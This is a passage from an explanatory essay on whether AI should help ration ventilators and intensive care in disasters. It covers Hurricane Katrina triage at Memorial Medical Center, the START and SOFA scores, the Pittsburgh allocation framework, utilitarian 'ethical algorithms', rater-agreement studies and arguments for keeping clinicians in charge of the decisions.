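# Should AI systems help allocate scarce lifesaving resources during disasters?

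## How patients are ranked when there is not enough care

Triage is the sorting of patients by priority for treatment when a hospital or rescue crew cannot treat everyone at once. Emergency departments do it every day, and on most days a low priority means little more than a longer wait, for example for someone with a sprained ankle. In a disaster, triage can determine who lives, because an earthquake, flood or pandemic can leave more dying patients than there are ventilators (machines that breathe for people whose lungs are failing), intensive care beds or rescuers. Clinicians have ranked patients by judgement, checklist and point score. Computers can already calculate some of those scores, and newer artificial intelligence (AI) systems can predict deaths or read a patient's chart, so doctors, ethicists and engineers now disagree about how much of the choosing a machine should do.

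### Triage without a rule: Memorial Medical Center

When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans on August 29, 2005, about 2,000 people were inside Memorial Medical Center, more than 200 of them patients. The journalist Sheri Fink (2009) used records and dozens of interviews to reconstruct what followed. Floodwater cut the hospital off. At about 2 a.m. on August 31, the backup generators stopped, and seven patients were on ventilators with roughly half an hour of battery left. The hospital's 246-page emergency plan contained no guidance for a complete power failure or for an evacuation through flooded streets.

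Doctors had agreed the day before that newborns in intensive care, pregnant women and critically ill adults should leave first, and that patients with do-not-resuscitate orders should leave last. Such an order only tells staff not to revive a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped. The doctor who proposed putting these patients last took it to mean they had terminal or irreversible conditions. Staff sorted the more than 100 patients still in the building into three groups. The 1s could sit up or walk, the 2s needed more help, and the 3s, who would go last, were very ill or had do-not-resuscitate orders. A nurse wrote each patient's number on a sheet of paper and taped it to the patient's chest. The staff who sorted the patients had little if any training in triage and followed no protocol.

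Mortuary workers later carried 45 bodies out of Memorial. Fink concluded that at least 17 patients had been injected with morphine, the sedative midazolam or both while rescuers were finally evacuating the hospital, and that several of them were almost certainly not near death at the time. State agents arrested a surgeon, Anna Pou, and two nurses in July 2006 over four of the deaths. Pou said that her role was to help patients through their pain, and a grand jury declined to indict her. A protocol could have settled beforehand how much weight a do-not-resuscitate order carries in ranking patients, who assigns the numbers and when someone must review them.

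### From normal care to crisis standards

American planners divide the strain on a hospital into three stages. In conventional care, the hospital uses its ordinary rooms, staff and supplies. In contingency care, it adapts and redistributes them to give patients something functionally equivalent to the usual treatment. When that fails, the hospital moves to crisis care, and the aim shifts from the best treatment for each patient to the greatest benefit for the population. According to *US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care*, a specialised triage team then makes the rationing decisions instead of the bedside doctors. Staff can be scarce as well as machines, and a ventilator is no use without someone trained to run it. *Clinical Guidelines for Diagnosis and Treatment of Botulism, 2021* (2021), written for a disease that often stops patients breathing,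 count space, staff, supplies and equipment as parts of the same pool of resources.

Crisis standards of care are the official rules for the last stage. The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2010) defines them as a substantial change in usual operations, made necessary by a pervasive or catastrophic disaster and formally declared by a state government. The declaration brings in special legal powers and protections for the clinicians who ration care. State rules differ even on what they ration. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* compares the written procedures of 32 states. Of these, 17 allocate critical care as a whole, 11 allocate a specific resource, most often the ventilator, and 4 allocate admission to hospital.

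COVID-19 put these plans into use. The table draws mainly on the Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2022), which covers the period through March 2, 2022.

| Place | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | April 17, 2020 | Order to the health commissioner to adopt and activate the state plan |
| Arizona | June 26, 2020 | Activation, with use left to each hospital's discretion |
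| New Mexico | December 10, 2020; October 25, 2021 | Activation, then an order to hospitals that ran to November 17, 2021 |
| Idaho | September 6 and 16, 2021; January 24, 2022 | Northern hospitals, then the whole state, then three health districts |
| Alaska | October 2, 2021 | Activation for 20 facilities |
| Colorado | November 9, 2021; January 7, 2022 | Hospital staffing, then emergency medical services |
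| District of Columbia | January 11, 2022 | Permission for health facilities to use crisis standards |

Idaho went furthest in adopting crisis standards of care. *Idaho enacts crisis hospital care standards amid COVID surge* (Boone, 2021) reported that the state quietly activated them in the north on a Monday and announced it the next morning. Ten days later, the standards took effect across Idaho (Wyoming Public Media, *Idaho Enters Crisis Standards Of Care, Region Struggles Against COVID-19 Surge*, 2021). In Alaska, distance made the shortage worse. The state's chief medical officer said that moving a patient to another hospital could take several flights and sometimes days (quoted in Advisory Board, 2021).

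Sources differ slightly on which states activated crisis standards of care. ASTHO's *Scarce Medical Resources Caused by COVID-19 Lead to Difficult Allocation Decisions*, from the association of state health officials, lists only Arizona and New Mexico for 2020, omitting New Hampshire's order. Some hospitals also activated crisis standards on their own. ANCOR's *Idaho, Montana and Alaska Announce Crisis Standards of Care at Hospitals* (2021) mentions individual systems in Montana and Alaska, and the Network for Public Health Law lists others in Delaware, Maryland and Nebraska. An activation permits rationing but does not show that any team refused a patient a ventilator, and Colorado's two activations did not concern ventilators.

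### START, question by question

Rescuers at a train crash or a collapsed building have no time for blood tests. START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, devised in 1983, lets a rescuer sort each casualty in under a minute. The rescuer works down a list of questions and stops at the first answer that determines the casualty's colour-coded priority.

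1. Can the person walk? Anyone who can gets a green tag, for minor injuries, and goes to a separate waiting area.
2. Is the person breathing? If not, the rescuer opens the airway. A person who still does not breathe gets a black tag, for dead or beyond help. A person who starts to breathe gets a red tag, for immediate treatment.
3. How fast is the breathing? More than 30 breaths a minute means red.
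4. Is blood reaching the limbs? No pulse at the wrist means red. Some versions use the nail bed instead: the rescuer presses it, and red follows if the colour takes more than two seconds to return.
5. Can the person follow a simple instruction, such as squeezing a hand? If not, red. If so, yellow, for treatment that can wait a while.

START does not rank patients within a colour, so a rescuer with ten red-tagged patients and two ambulances must still choose who goes first. It also does not account for how many ambulances there are. Fink counted at least nine well-recognised triage systems, with no consensus among them, and described a study in which experienced rescuers sorted the same patients in widely different ways.

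### The SOFA score, organ by organ

Hospitals have more information about each patient, and most crisis standards use it to calculate a SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). According to *Simulating crisis triage*, a 2026 methods paper, almost all such standards use SOFA for short-term prognosis. The score gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total between 0 (no failure) and 24. The thresholds below are from *The SOFA score* by Lambden, Laterre and colleagues (2019), except for the platelet unit, which is from *Application Prospect of the SOFA Score and Related Modification Research Progress*.

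| Organ system and measure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs: oxygen ratio (mmHg) | 400 or more | under 400 | under 300 | under 200, with breathing support | under 100, with breathing support |
| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | under 6 |
| Circulation: mean arterial pressure (mmHg), or drug dose (µg/kg/min) | 70 or more | under 70 | dopamine up to 5, or any dobutamine | dopamine above 5, or epinephrine or norepinephrine up to 0.1 | dopamine above 15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine above 0.1 |
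| Liver: bilirubin (mg/dL) | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | 12 or more |
| Clotting: platelets (thousands per µL) | 150 or more | under 150 | under 100 | under 50 | under 20 |
| Kidneys: creatinine (mg/dL), or urine per day | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or under 500 ml | 5.0 or more, or under 200 ml |

The oxygen ratio is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, which is 0.21 for ordinary air. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates eye opening, speech and movement, from 3 for deep coma to 15 for fully awake. The drugs in the circulation row support a failing heart or blood pressure, so a patient who needs them scores higher even if their blood pressure reads normal. Bilirubin is a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, and creatinine is one that builds up when the kidneys fail. For each organ, the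 scorer uses the worst value from the past 24 hours.

A hypothetical patient would score 9 with an oxygen ratio of 150 on breathing support (3 points), a small dose of norepinephrine (3), creatinine of 2.5 (2), a coma score of 14 (1), and normal liver function and platelets (0). The total would be 8 if the same patient were not yet on breathing support, because a ratio of 150 then earns only 2 points. It would also be 8 if the patient were on breathing support but already sedated, with no earlier coma score recorded, under a rule Lambden and colleagues propose for clinical trials that assumes a normal coma score of 15. Such differences add noise to a trial, but they could also change a patient's place in a queue for a ventilator.

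The experts who created SOFA in the 1990s meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict who would die, although the two are related. SOFA-2, an update published in October 2025, kept the six organ systems but reset the thresholds using data from 3.34 million patient encounters (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*). One change is directly relevant to disasters. Staff can now give a full lung score to patients who lack advanced breathing support because none is available (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025, *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*). The two versions are not interchangeable. Ono, Uchino and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, calculated both scores for 134,528 admissions in Japan and found that brain, heart and lung points mostly rose, while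 kidney points rose for some patients and fell for others. A protocol with a numerical cut-off therefore has to specify which version it uses.

### A full ventilator protocol: the Pittsburgh framework

Severity scores measure how sick patients are, but putting the less sick patient first is a moral decision. *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions* (Aquino, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) found "naïve objectivism" in guidelines that rely on medical scores as if they settled that decision. Thirteen of the 21 guidelines it reviewed, all from outside the United States, explicitly commit to the greatest benefit for the greatest number.

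The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (version of April 9, 2021) explains its moral choices more fully than most such policies. It is based on a proposal by the physicians Douglas White and Bernard Lo. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* describes that proposal and New York State's protocol as the two most prominent in the country. The Pittsburgh policy takes effect only when demand for critical care exceeds capacity, or is about to, and robust efforts to transfer patients elsewhere have failed. It then covers everyone who needs critical care, including patients whose illness is unrelated to the pandemic.

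The treating doctor does not decide. Each hospital appoints triage officers, generally critical care or emergency physicians, and gives the officer on duty a nurse and a record-keeper if it can spare them. Shifts last no more than 13 hours. The team tries to finish its first assessment within 90 minutes and adds up points, where a lower total means a higher priority:

- 1 to 4 points for the risk of dying in hospital: 1 for a risk below 25%, 2 for 25 to 49%, 3 for 50 to 75% and 4 above that.
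- 4 points if clinicians expect an end-stage condition to kill the patient within a year even after recovery from the acute illness, and otherwise none.
- 1 point off for frontline essential workers, a group that takes in bus drivers and grocery clerks as well as nurses.
- 1 point off for people who live in the most deprived neighbourhoods, according to an index that staff look up from the home address.

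To estimate the risk of death, the drafters preferred LAPS2, a score based largely on laboratory results, to SOFA, which they considered inaccurate for COVID-19 and biased against Black patients. The document gives the scale as 1 to 8, though a patient with a score of 1 would drop to −1 after both deductions. If patients have equal scores but significantly different ages, the younger goes first, because younger people have had less chance to live through life's stages. If their ages are also close, the team draws lots.

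No diagnosis, disability or age excludes a patient. Rank does not depend on quality of life or on life expectancy beyond the first year, so a patient expected to live three years ranks the same as one expected to live thirty.

At least twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers decide which scores qualify a patient for a bed, based on the beds available and the new cases they expect over the next several days. They may use the raw scores or group them into red (1 to 3), orange (4 and 5) and yellow (6 to 8). Patients who do not get a bed receive treatment to relieve their symptoms, and the team reassesses them each day.

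Patients receive a ventilator for a trial period whose length depends on the disease, and the team reassesses them periodically. Patients who improve keep the ventilator. If a patient has deteriorated substantially and others are waiting, staff tell the patient or family and then withdraw it. A catastrophe such as a massive stroke can end the trial early. Staff may not take a ventilator from someone who already depended on it at home. The text is less clear about a patient who neither improves nor gets much worse.

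Families and clinicians can appeal a refusal or withdrawal of care, but not on the ground that they object to the framework itself. They can appeal a first refusal only if they believe there is an error in the score or the tie-breaker, which the team checks by recalculating. A separate committee of at least three people hears appeals against withdrawals.

### Three patients and one ventilator

Suppose three patients arrive together. A has a SOFA score of 5, B has 9 and C has 13. With a ventilator their chances of survival are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and without one all three will die. There is one ventilator. (The numbers are invented, and real ones are never this certain.)

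Suppose three patients, A, B and C, need the same ventilator. Each will die without it, and their chances of surviving with it are 80%, 50% and 20%. The START triage system does not help choose between them, because almost anyone who needs a ventilator this badly gets a red tag, which marks patients for immediate treatment. Giving the ventilator to A maximizes the expected number of survivors. Over 100 such trios, this policy would save about 80 people, while a lottery with equal odds would save about 50. But the policy leaves B and C no chance of surviving, while the lottery gives B a one in six chance and C one in fifteen.

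Many protocols would exclude C before comparing the three patients. Fiest, Krewulak and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak*, reviewed 52 triage protocols, 29 of which were decision trees. Eighteen of those 29 used SOFA to exclude patients, and ten of the eighteen excluded patients with scores above 11. Under the Pittsburgh framework, C remains eligible. The patients' risks of death are 20%, 50% and 80%, so A gets 1 point, B gets 3 and C gets 4. A has the lowest score and gets the ventilator.

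Small changes to the example reverse that result. If A also has a condition that will probably be fatal within a year, A's total rises to 5, behind both B and C, and the ventilator goes to B. If instead B is a bus driver from a very deprived neighbourhood, B's score falls from 3 to 1, tying with A's, and the younger of the two goes first. In a hospital that sorts by colour, A and B are both red from the start, so age or a lottery would presumably decide between them, although one has an 80% chance and the other 50%.

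Suppose instead that B arrived a day earlier and is slowly improving on the ventilator when A comes in. If B's chance of survival is still 0.5, moving the ventilator to A would raise the expected number of survivors from 0.5 to 0.8, so a program designed only to maximise survivors would move it. The Pittsburgh team would leave B on the ventilator, because it withdraws a ventilator when a patient deteriorates, not when someone with better odds arrives.

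### What kind of machine, and for which task

People in this debate use the word "algorithm" for very different things. SOFA and the Pittsburgh points are scoring rules, which are fixed, published formulas that turn measurements into a priority. A nurse applying either rule by hand should get the same answer as a computer, though Lobo and colleagues point out that SOFA-2 suits automatic calculation from electronic records.

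A learned model is a program that makes predictions from patterns in past patient data. Fiest and colleagues found one among the protocols they reviewed, an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees fitted to old records. It uses age, vital signs and laboratory results, and can detect combinations of these that no committee would think to write down. In Pittsburgh, a family can appeal by asking the team to recalculate the patient's score, but recalculating a learned model's prediction means running the same program again.

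A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained on enormous amounts of text and can answer questions or follow instructions. It could fill in a SOFA form from a patient's chart, apply the Pittsburgh rules, or recommend which patient should be treated first. The ranking comes from the model itself only in the last case. A hospital could also use a model for the paperwork and a fixed rule for the ranking.

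The tasks an AI system could do in a disaster differ just as much. It could forecast how many patients will arrive next week, propose where to send spare ventilators, or search drone footage for survivors on rooftops. All of these tasks affect who lives, even though none of them ranks one identified patient against another. The Pittsburgh cut-off depends partly on expected arrivals, so a forecast that is too high might restrict ventilators to patients with scores of 1 to 3. Patient C, with 4 points, could then die while a ventilator sat unused, reserved for patients who never came. A search program that misses people under trees also lowers their chance of rescue, though nobody intended it to.

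For individual patients, an AI system could calculate SOFA scores or estimate the risk of death, and leave the triage team to decide how to use the results. It could also rank patients by weighing that risk against other factors in a protocol, such as age or a dangerous job. Finally, it could decide when to withdraw treatment, which means taking a ventilator from someone who is alive on it. The Pittsburgh drafters gave withdrawal decisions a stronger appeals process than initial allocation decisions because they thought withdrawal depended more on clinical judgement. A system that took over reassessment would have to quickly give the appeal committee grounds it could check, because another patient would already be waiting for the ventilator.

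## The case for letting an algorithm rank patients

People who want an algorithm to rank patients expect it to save more lives, hold everyone to the same rule and work faster than a committee. They also argue that the public can debate written criteria before a disaster, and that a rule spares clinicians from choosing who dies. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, give the philosophical grounds and outline what they call an ethical algorithm for allocating ventilators, a flowchart that a doctor could follow on paper. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, suggests programming such procedures into AI, which he thinks can gather the relevant facts far better than people.

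### The utilitarian grounds

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right action is the one expected to do the most good, counting everyone's well-being equally. A utilitarian calculates the expected good of an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson draw several rules of thumb from this. Doctors should prefer patients who are more likely to survive and patients who need a ventilator for less time, because a ventilator that one patient would use for four weeks could instead serve four patients who need it for a week each. They should also ignore order of arrival and the difference between withholding a ventilator and withdrawing one, so they should be willing to move a ventilator from a patient with a poor outlook to a new patient with a better one.

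A strict utilitarian would work out the consequences of each decision separately. A doctor with several dying patients has no time for that, so the three philosophers recommend simple rules that do the most good overall, even if a rule sometimes gives the wrong answer. They argue that a society should know how many lives it gives up when it puts another value first, but they do not claim that utilitarianism is the whole of ethics.

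Other moral theories can also support ranking patients by their chance of survival. One such theory judges a policy by whether you would choose it without knowing which patient you will be. Suppose patients A, B and C have 80%, 50% and 20% chances of surviving with the only ventilator. Your chance of surviving is about 27% if the ventilator always goes to A and about 17% with a lottery, so someone who cares only about surviving would choose the ranking.

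### The ethical algorithm, step by step

Savulescu, Vergano and colleagues (2020), in *An ethical algorithm for rationing life sustaining treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic*, set out the procedure in full.

1. Ask what the patient wants. Doctors must respect a competent refusal, but they may have to turn down a request.
2. Check how urgent the need is. A patient who can wait tries a lighter treatment first, such as oxygen through a pressurised mask.
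3. Compare supply with demand. If there are enough ventilators, everyone who needs one gets one, usually in order of arrival. If not, the hospital tries to find more before it rations.
4. Calculate each patient's chance of survival, adjusted for how long the patient will need the ventilator.
5. Sort patients into high, moderate and low priority. Patients in the low group usually receive ward care or palliative care.
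6. If a group has more patients than ventilators, choose among them by a second rule.

The adjusted figure in step 4 is the resource adjusted probability ratio:

ratio = chance of survival ÷ (patient's expected stay ÷ average stay)

A patient with a 50% chance of survival who will probably stay 10 days, twice the average of 5, gets a ratio of 25%. This adjustment can reverse a ranking based on survival alone. Suppose the average stay is instead 10 days. A has an 80% chance of survival but needs the ventilator for 20 days, while B has a 50% chance and needs it for 10. A's ratio is 40% and B's is 50%, so B goes first. Over 100 days, one ventilator could treat five patients like A, of whom four would survive, or ten patients like B, of whom five would.

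The cut-offs between the groups depend on supply. Savulescu and colleagues suggest roughly 80% survival for high priority, rising to 90% in extreme scarcity, and below 10% or even 5% for low priority. For step 6, they suggest a lottery, a minimum length or quality of life after treatment (five years, for example), priority for younger patients or for health workers infected on the job, or a time-limited trial of treatment. They consider all of these potentially defensible and leave the choice to each society. The clinician still makes the final decision, but not on the basis of "personal values, conscience, intuition, religion or idiosyncrasy".

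### Lives saved in simulations

Donat, Mellati and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients*, estimated how many lives a ranking could save. They applied a national triage protocol to the records of 225 COVID-19 patients whom three French hospitals had treated in intensive care without triage in spring 2020, ranking patients at admission and again after 7 to 10 days. They assumed that every patient in the lowest group would have died without intensive care, and that the freed bed-days would have gone to new patients with better prospects. Under these assumptions, triage would have saved an estimated net 28 to 40 lives. But 13 of the 30 patients whom the protocol would have placed in the lowest group at admission had left intensive care alive.

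*Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Bartenschlager, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect, but its evidence is weaker. The researchers simulated a full 60-bed unit with data from 1,083 patients in Augsburg, Germany, and compared ten policies for choosing who should give up a bed to someone in the queue. With no such exchanges, about 24% of the patients in the unit died. Random choice and first come, first served did little or no better. Ranking by SAPS II, a severity score similar in purpose to SOFA, cut the death rate to 5.7% in the most extreme scenario. However, the simulation counted only deaths inside the unit, so a policy that moves the sickest patients out will lower that rate even if they die on a ward the next day.

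Many clinicians already accept the aim of doing the most good overall. *Ethical factors determining ECMO allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Dao, Savulescu and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 48 people, mostly intensive care doctors, who work with ECMO, a scarce machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. Most ranked this aim above giving every patient an equal chance. Yet 56% said that during the pandemic they would continue ECMO if the family objected to their team's recommendation to stop. Supporters of algorithms could fairly cite this gap between principle and practice, though the sample was small and two of the survey's authors had helped write the ethical algorithm.

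### Whether a rule makes rankings consistent

A rule treats patients alike only if different people who apply it reach the same answer. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which corrects for the matches that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors sort patients into four groups, use each group equally often and agree on 64% of the patients. They would agree on 25% by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.64 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 0.52. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A weighted version gives partial credit when the doctors choose different but similar groups.

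Ramos, Perondi and colleagues (2016), in *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, tested a computerised rule at a hospital in São Paulo. A doctor answers four questions about each patient:

- Does the patient need active treatment, such as a ventilator, or only monitoring?
- How serious are the patient's other illnesses?
- How independent was the patient in daily life?
- Does the doctor expect the patient to survive, and with what disability?

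The program converts the answers into a priority from 1 to 4. Nine senior physicians read forty case descriptions drawn from real patients, gave each a priority by intuition, and answered the four questions without seeing the program's result. Agreement between physicians, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.61 for the program's priorities and 0.51 for the intuitive ones. A typical pair of physicians reached the same priority in 64% of cases with the program and 49% without it.

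The physicians agreed least about survival, with a kappa of 0.52, against 0.74 or more for each of the other questions. This disagreement has a limited effect on the program's priorities, because the survival answer matters only for patients with advanced disease who could still look after themselves. It is less clear that the program's priorities were more correct. Two investigators who had seen the complete records set their own priorities. Agreement with them was 0.72 for the program's priorities and 0.62 for priorities set by intuition, a difference that chance could easily explain.

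The University of California's rationing policy, which borrows heavily from the proposal behind the Pittsburgh framework, did worse. Emeruwa (2023), in *Critical Care in a Healthcare Crisis*, analysed 139 pairs of ratings from hospitals in Los Angeles, where two people independently placed the same intensive care patient in one of six colour categories. The first rater, often a nurse, used software that fetched laboratory values automatically. The second, always a doctor, reviewed the chart. Kappa was only 0.32, but that figure is unweighted, so it looks worse than it would on the São Paulo scale. In *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, the same ratings counted as "fair" without weights and "moderate" with them. However, Emeruwa's intraclass correlation, which accounts for the size of each disagreement, was still poor at 0.37.

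The raters mostly agreed about which chronic illnesses a patient had. They differed more over judgements such as whether a patient qualified for an exemption from ranking, which brought top priority. The first raters granted 14 exemptions and the doctors granted 4. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, raters using a tool for ambulance crews also disagreed, spreading nine of thirty cases across all four priority levels. Agreement rose only from 0.60 to 0.62, on a scale similar to kappa, when the researchers ignored the raters' manual upgrades, so most of the disagreement came from how people read the cases rather than from overriding the tool.

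A fixed rule seems to improve somewhat on intuition, but much of the inconsistency returns because people differ in what they enter. This strengthens the argument for automating data entry too. A program that reads charts directly can give the same answer every time, though it will also repeat any misreading.

### Speed, and relief from choosing

Committees are slow, while a computer can apply a scoring rule almost instantly once it has the data. In *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, practice sessions took triage teams 56 minutes on average, though there was no time pressure and a real team might move faster. Many members did not know the guidelines in detail. The teams ranked patients similarly but often gave different reasons.

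Some current proposals would have a language model read the data too. Aaron Lai and Li-Lin Liang's *Digital First Responder* (2026), an article from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, proposes using one to "triage at scale" after disasters such as earthquakes. Its example is a 69-year-old man with a small cut on his head who is walking around helping others. A field clinician would probably rate him low risk, but he takes warfarin, which stops blood from clotting, and could be bleeding inside his skull. A language model with access to his records could flag the danger in seconds.

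Lai built a prototype on a small model that a hospital could run itself, and tested it on 100 cases from an emergency medicine handbook. It gave the exact urgency level in 56% of cases, against 59% for humans in earlier research, and rated only two cases as less urgent than they were. It tended to overrate urgency, which is sensible in an ordinary emergency department, where the result is often an extra test. In a disaster, overrating too many patients would fill the front of the queue with people who could have waited. Lai and Liang leave the final decision to a clinician.

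Interviews give some support to the argument that an algorithm would relieve clinicians of a burden. In *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 clinicians and ethicists who had rehearsed rationing in Washington State. An ethicist said such choices carried a "heavy, heavy moral price". One doctor, who could not imagine working out the principles alone, said it was "nice to have something handed off to you". But a participant who was both an ethicist and a nurse felt that letting someone else decide in advance which information counted violated a clinician's basic obligations. An emergency physician objected to breaking ties at random and said, "We need humans to make this decision". The teams had a framework to follow but still estimated each patient's survival themselves, so their relief did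 not come from handing the ranking to a machine.

### What the ranking maximises

The main objection is that a ranking can hide a choice about what to maximise. Suppose A is 80 years old, B is 25 and C is 40, with the same chances of survival as before. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson say an 80-year-old has about 9 years left on average. Savulescu gives a 20-year-old roughly 60 more years and a 60-year-old roughly 20, so B might have 55 and C 40. Suppose also that B would survive with severe brain damage, and the rule counts each of those years as a fifth of a healthy one. The table multiplies each patient's chance of survival by what the rule counts.

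| What the rule maximises | A (age 80) | B (age 25) | C (age 40) | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| Years of life | 7.2 | 27.5 | 8.0 | B |
| Years of life, adjusted for quality | 7.2 | 5.5 | 8.0 | C |

Each patient ranks first under one of the three rules, even though the medical predictions are the same under all three. More accurate predictions would not settle which rule to use.

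Utilitarianism supports the bottom row, because it values well-being rather than the number of people alive. The ethical algorithm starts from the top row instead. Savulescu concedes that it is "only partly utilitarian" and explains that saving the most lives seemed the least controversial place to begin. That was also the strongest relevant preference in the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that collected 40 million choices about whom driverless cars should spare. Even with this starting point, a technical setting can change which patient gets the ventilator. If all three patients need it for an average time and the high-priority cut-off is 80%, A gets it. Raising the cut-off to 90% moves A into the moderate group with B, where a rule that favours the young would choose B.

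In a learned model, the choice of which patients to favour can be implicit in the outcome that developers train it to predict. A model that predicts deaths in hospital favours patients who will leave alive, even if they die a month later. A model that predicts survival after one year could rank the same patients differently. A clinician who sees only a risk score might not know which outcome the developers chose, or that they chose it because hospitals record it.

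Supporters reply that clinicians also maximise something, and that a written objective is easier to contest than an unstated one. At Memorial Medical Center, no outsider could challenge beforehand the decision to put patients with do-not-resuscitate orders last. By contrast, critics could challenge American states' triage plans because the criteria were written down. In March 2020, *The New York Times* reported that some of these plans told hospitals not to offer ventilators to people above a certain age or with conditions such as severe intellectual disability. The federal civil rights office responded that hospitals should not deny care on the basis of stereotypes or judgements about quality of life. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* reports that advocacy groups also criticised state plans as potentially discriminatory.

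This reply is convincing for a published scoring rule, because a critic can identify the line that should be removed. It is weaker for a learned model. Developers can publish what the model predicts, but critics cannot remove one objectionable line from thousands of fitted decision trees. Open debate also doesn't guarantee a fair rule. In the surveys that Savulescu cites, the public preferred saving people without disabilities to saving people with them.

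## The case for leaving the decision to clinicians, and whether their review is real

A hospital can use a machine-learning model without letting it rank patients. The AI supplies facts and forecasts, such as a SOFA score, an estimate of survival or the number of patients likely to arrive by morning, and people decide who gets the ventilator. Supporters say that clinicians know things that aren't in the medical record, that patients are entitled to be judged as individuals and told the reasons for a decision, and that doctors owe their patients a duty of care that a program cannot take over. But this arrangement is worthwhile only if the people deciding actually check the AI's output. Experiments suggest that clinicians often accept its mistakes and also disregard good advice.

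### What the record leaves out

A risk model can only use what someone has entered. A nurse may have noticed that a patient is tiring, or heard from his daughter that he never wanted a ventilator, and the chart may include neither fact. Records are less complete during disasters because busy staff write less down, and a power failure can cut off access to them. O'Mathúna (2024), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Disaster Medicine*, notes that AI output depends on data quality, but leaves open who is responsible for monitoring that quality and what follows if inequities have influenced the data. O'Mathúna does not say who should decide between patients.

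People can remove the cases that a program cannot judge. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a program in Sweden that recommends which of several waiting patients should get the next ambulance. Dispatchers first had to set aside any case in which something other than medical risk affected the choice, and the program compared only the remaining patients. For example, one patient might be much closer to the free ambulance, or outdoors and at risk of hypothermia, or already have a nurse with them.

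A model can also use what clinicians know once someone types it into the record. Of the 2,367 inputs to the Swedish program, 1,432 were words and two-word phrases from free-text notes. And when a model has good records, clinicians may have little to add. At seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, more than 500 nurses predicted at triage which patients would need admission, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. Across 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4%, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Combining the two did no better than the model alone. If the nurses had known much that the model lacked, the combination should have helped.

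That result comes from working emergency departments, and the model had learned from 1.8 million earlier visits. Conditions at Memorial Medical Center after its generators stopped were very different. Even there, if a model lacks knowledge, people must supply facts and flag exceptions, but it doesn't follow that they must also rank the patients.

### Judging the individual and giving reasons

A survival estimate of 30% means that about 30 of 100 similar patients would live. A patient might reasonably want someone to check whether he resembles the other 99. *Decisions on the allocation of intensive care resources* (Marckmann, Neitzke and colleagues, 2020), guidance drawn up with eight German professional societies, gives priority to patients who are more likely to survive with intensive care, but calls for clinicians to assess that chance as carefully as possible for each person. Advanced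 cancer or heart failure may count against a patient, but only as far as it lowers the chance of surviving the current illness, and no diagnosis excludes anyone. SOFA and similar scores are one of six kinds of information clinicians consider, along with the patient's wishes, current condition, other illnesses, general frailty and laboratory results.

The German rule also specifies who decides. The group should include two doctors experienced in intensive care and, if possible, an experienced nurse, with an ethicist or another specialist joining when necessary. The societies call this the multiple-eyes principle. The group should aim for consensus, and the hospital should have a procedure for disagreements. They document each decision and explain it to the patient and, as far as possible, the family. Paramedics and emergency doctors outside the hospital should not ration intensive care, because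 they cannot examine patients fully and do not know how many beds are free.

The opinion on scarce resources in the American Medical Association's code of medical ethics likewise requires an explanation to patients who are denied a resource, and to the public. It allows policies to consider urgency of need, the likelihood and duration of benefit, and change in quality of life, but does not allow them to consider social worth or a patient's contribution to the illness. It does not require a person to make each choice. When patients do not differ substantially, it calls for an "objective, flexible, transparent mechanism", which could be a published formula or a lottery.

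A program can also produce explanations. An American triage tool described later in this section calculates how much each input, such as a fast pulse, changed a patient's estimated risk, and turns the result into a sentence for the nurse. That sentence is useful for finding an error, but a clinician who only passes it on has not answered a family who asks why their father should go without the ventilator because his chance of survival is lower.

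### Loyalty to one patient

According to the AMA, a doctor's primary ethical obligation is to promote the well-being of patients, and rationing policies can interfere with it. *Triage and Allocation of Neurocritical Care Resources During the COVID 19 Pandemic* (Gessler, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 survey of 50 German specialists in intensive care for brain and nerve disease, who were uncomfortable handing over responsibility for their patients. They wanted at least one specialist from their field on any triage team, and 59% wanted such specialists to guide the team that triaged patients already in their units.

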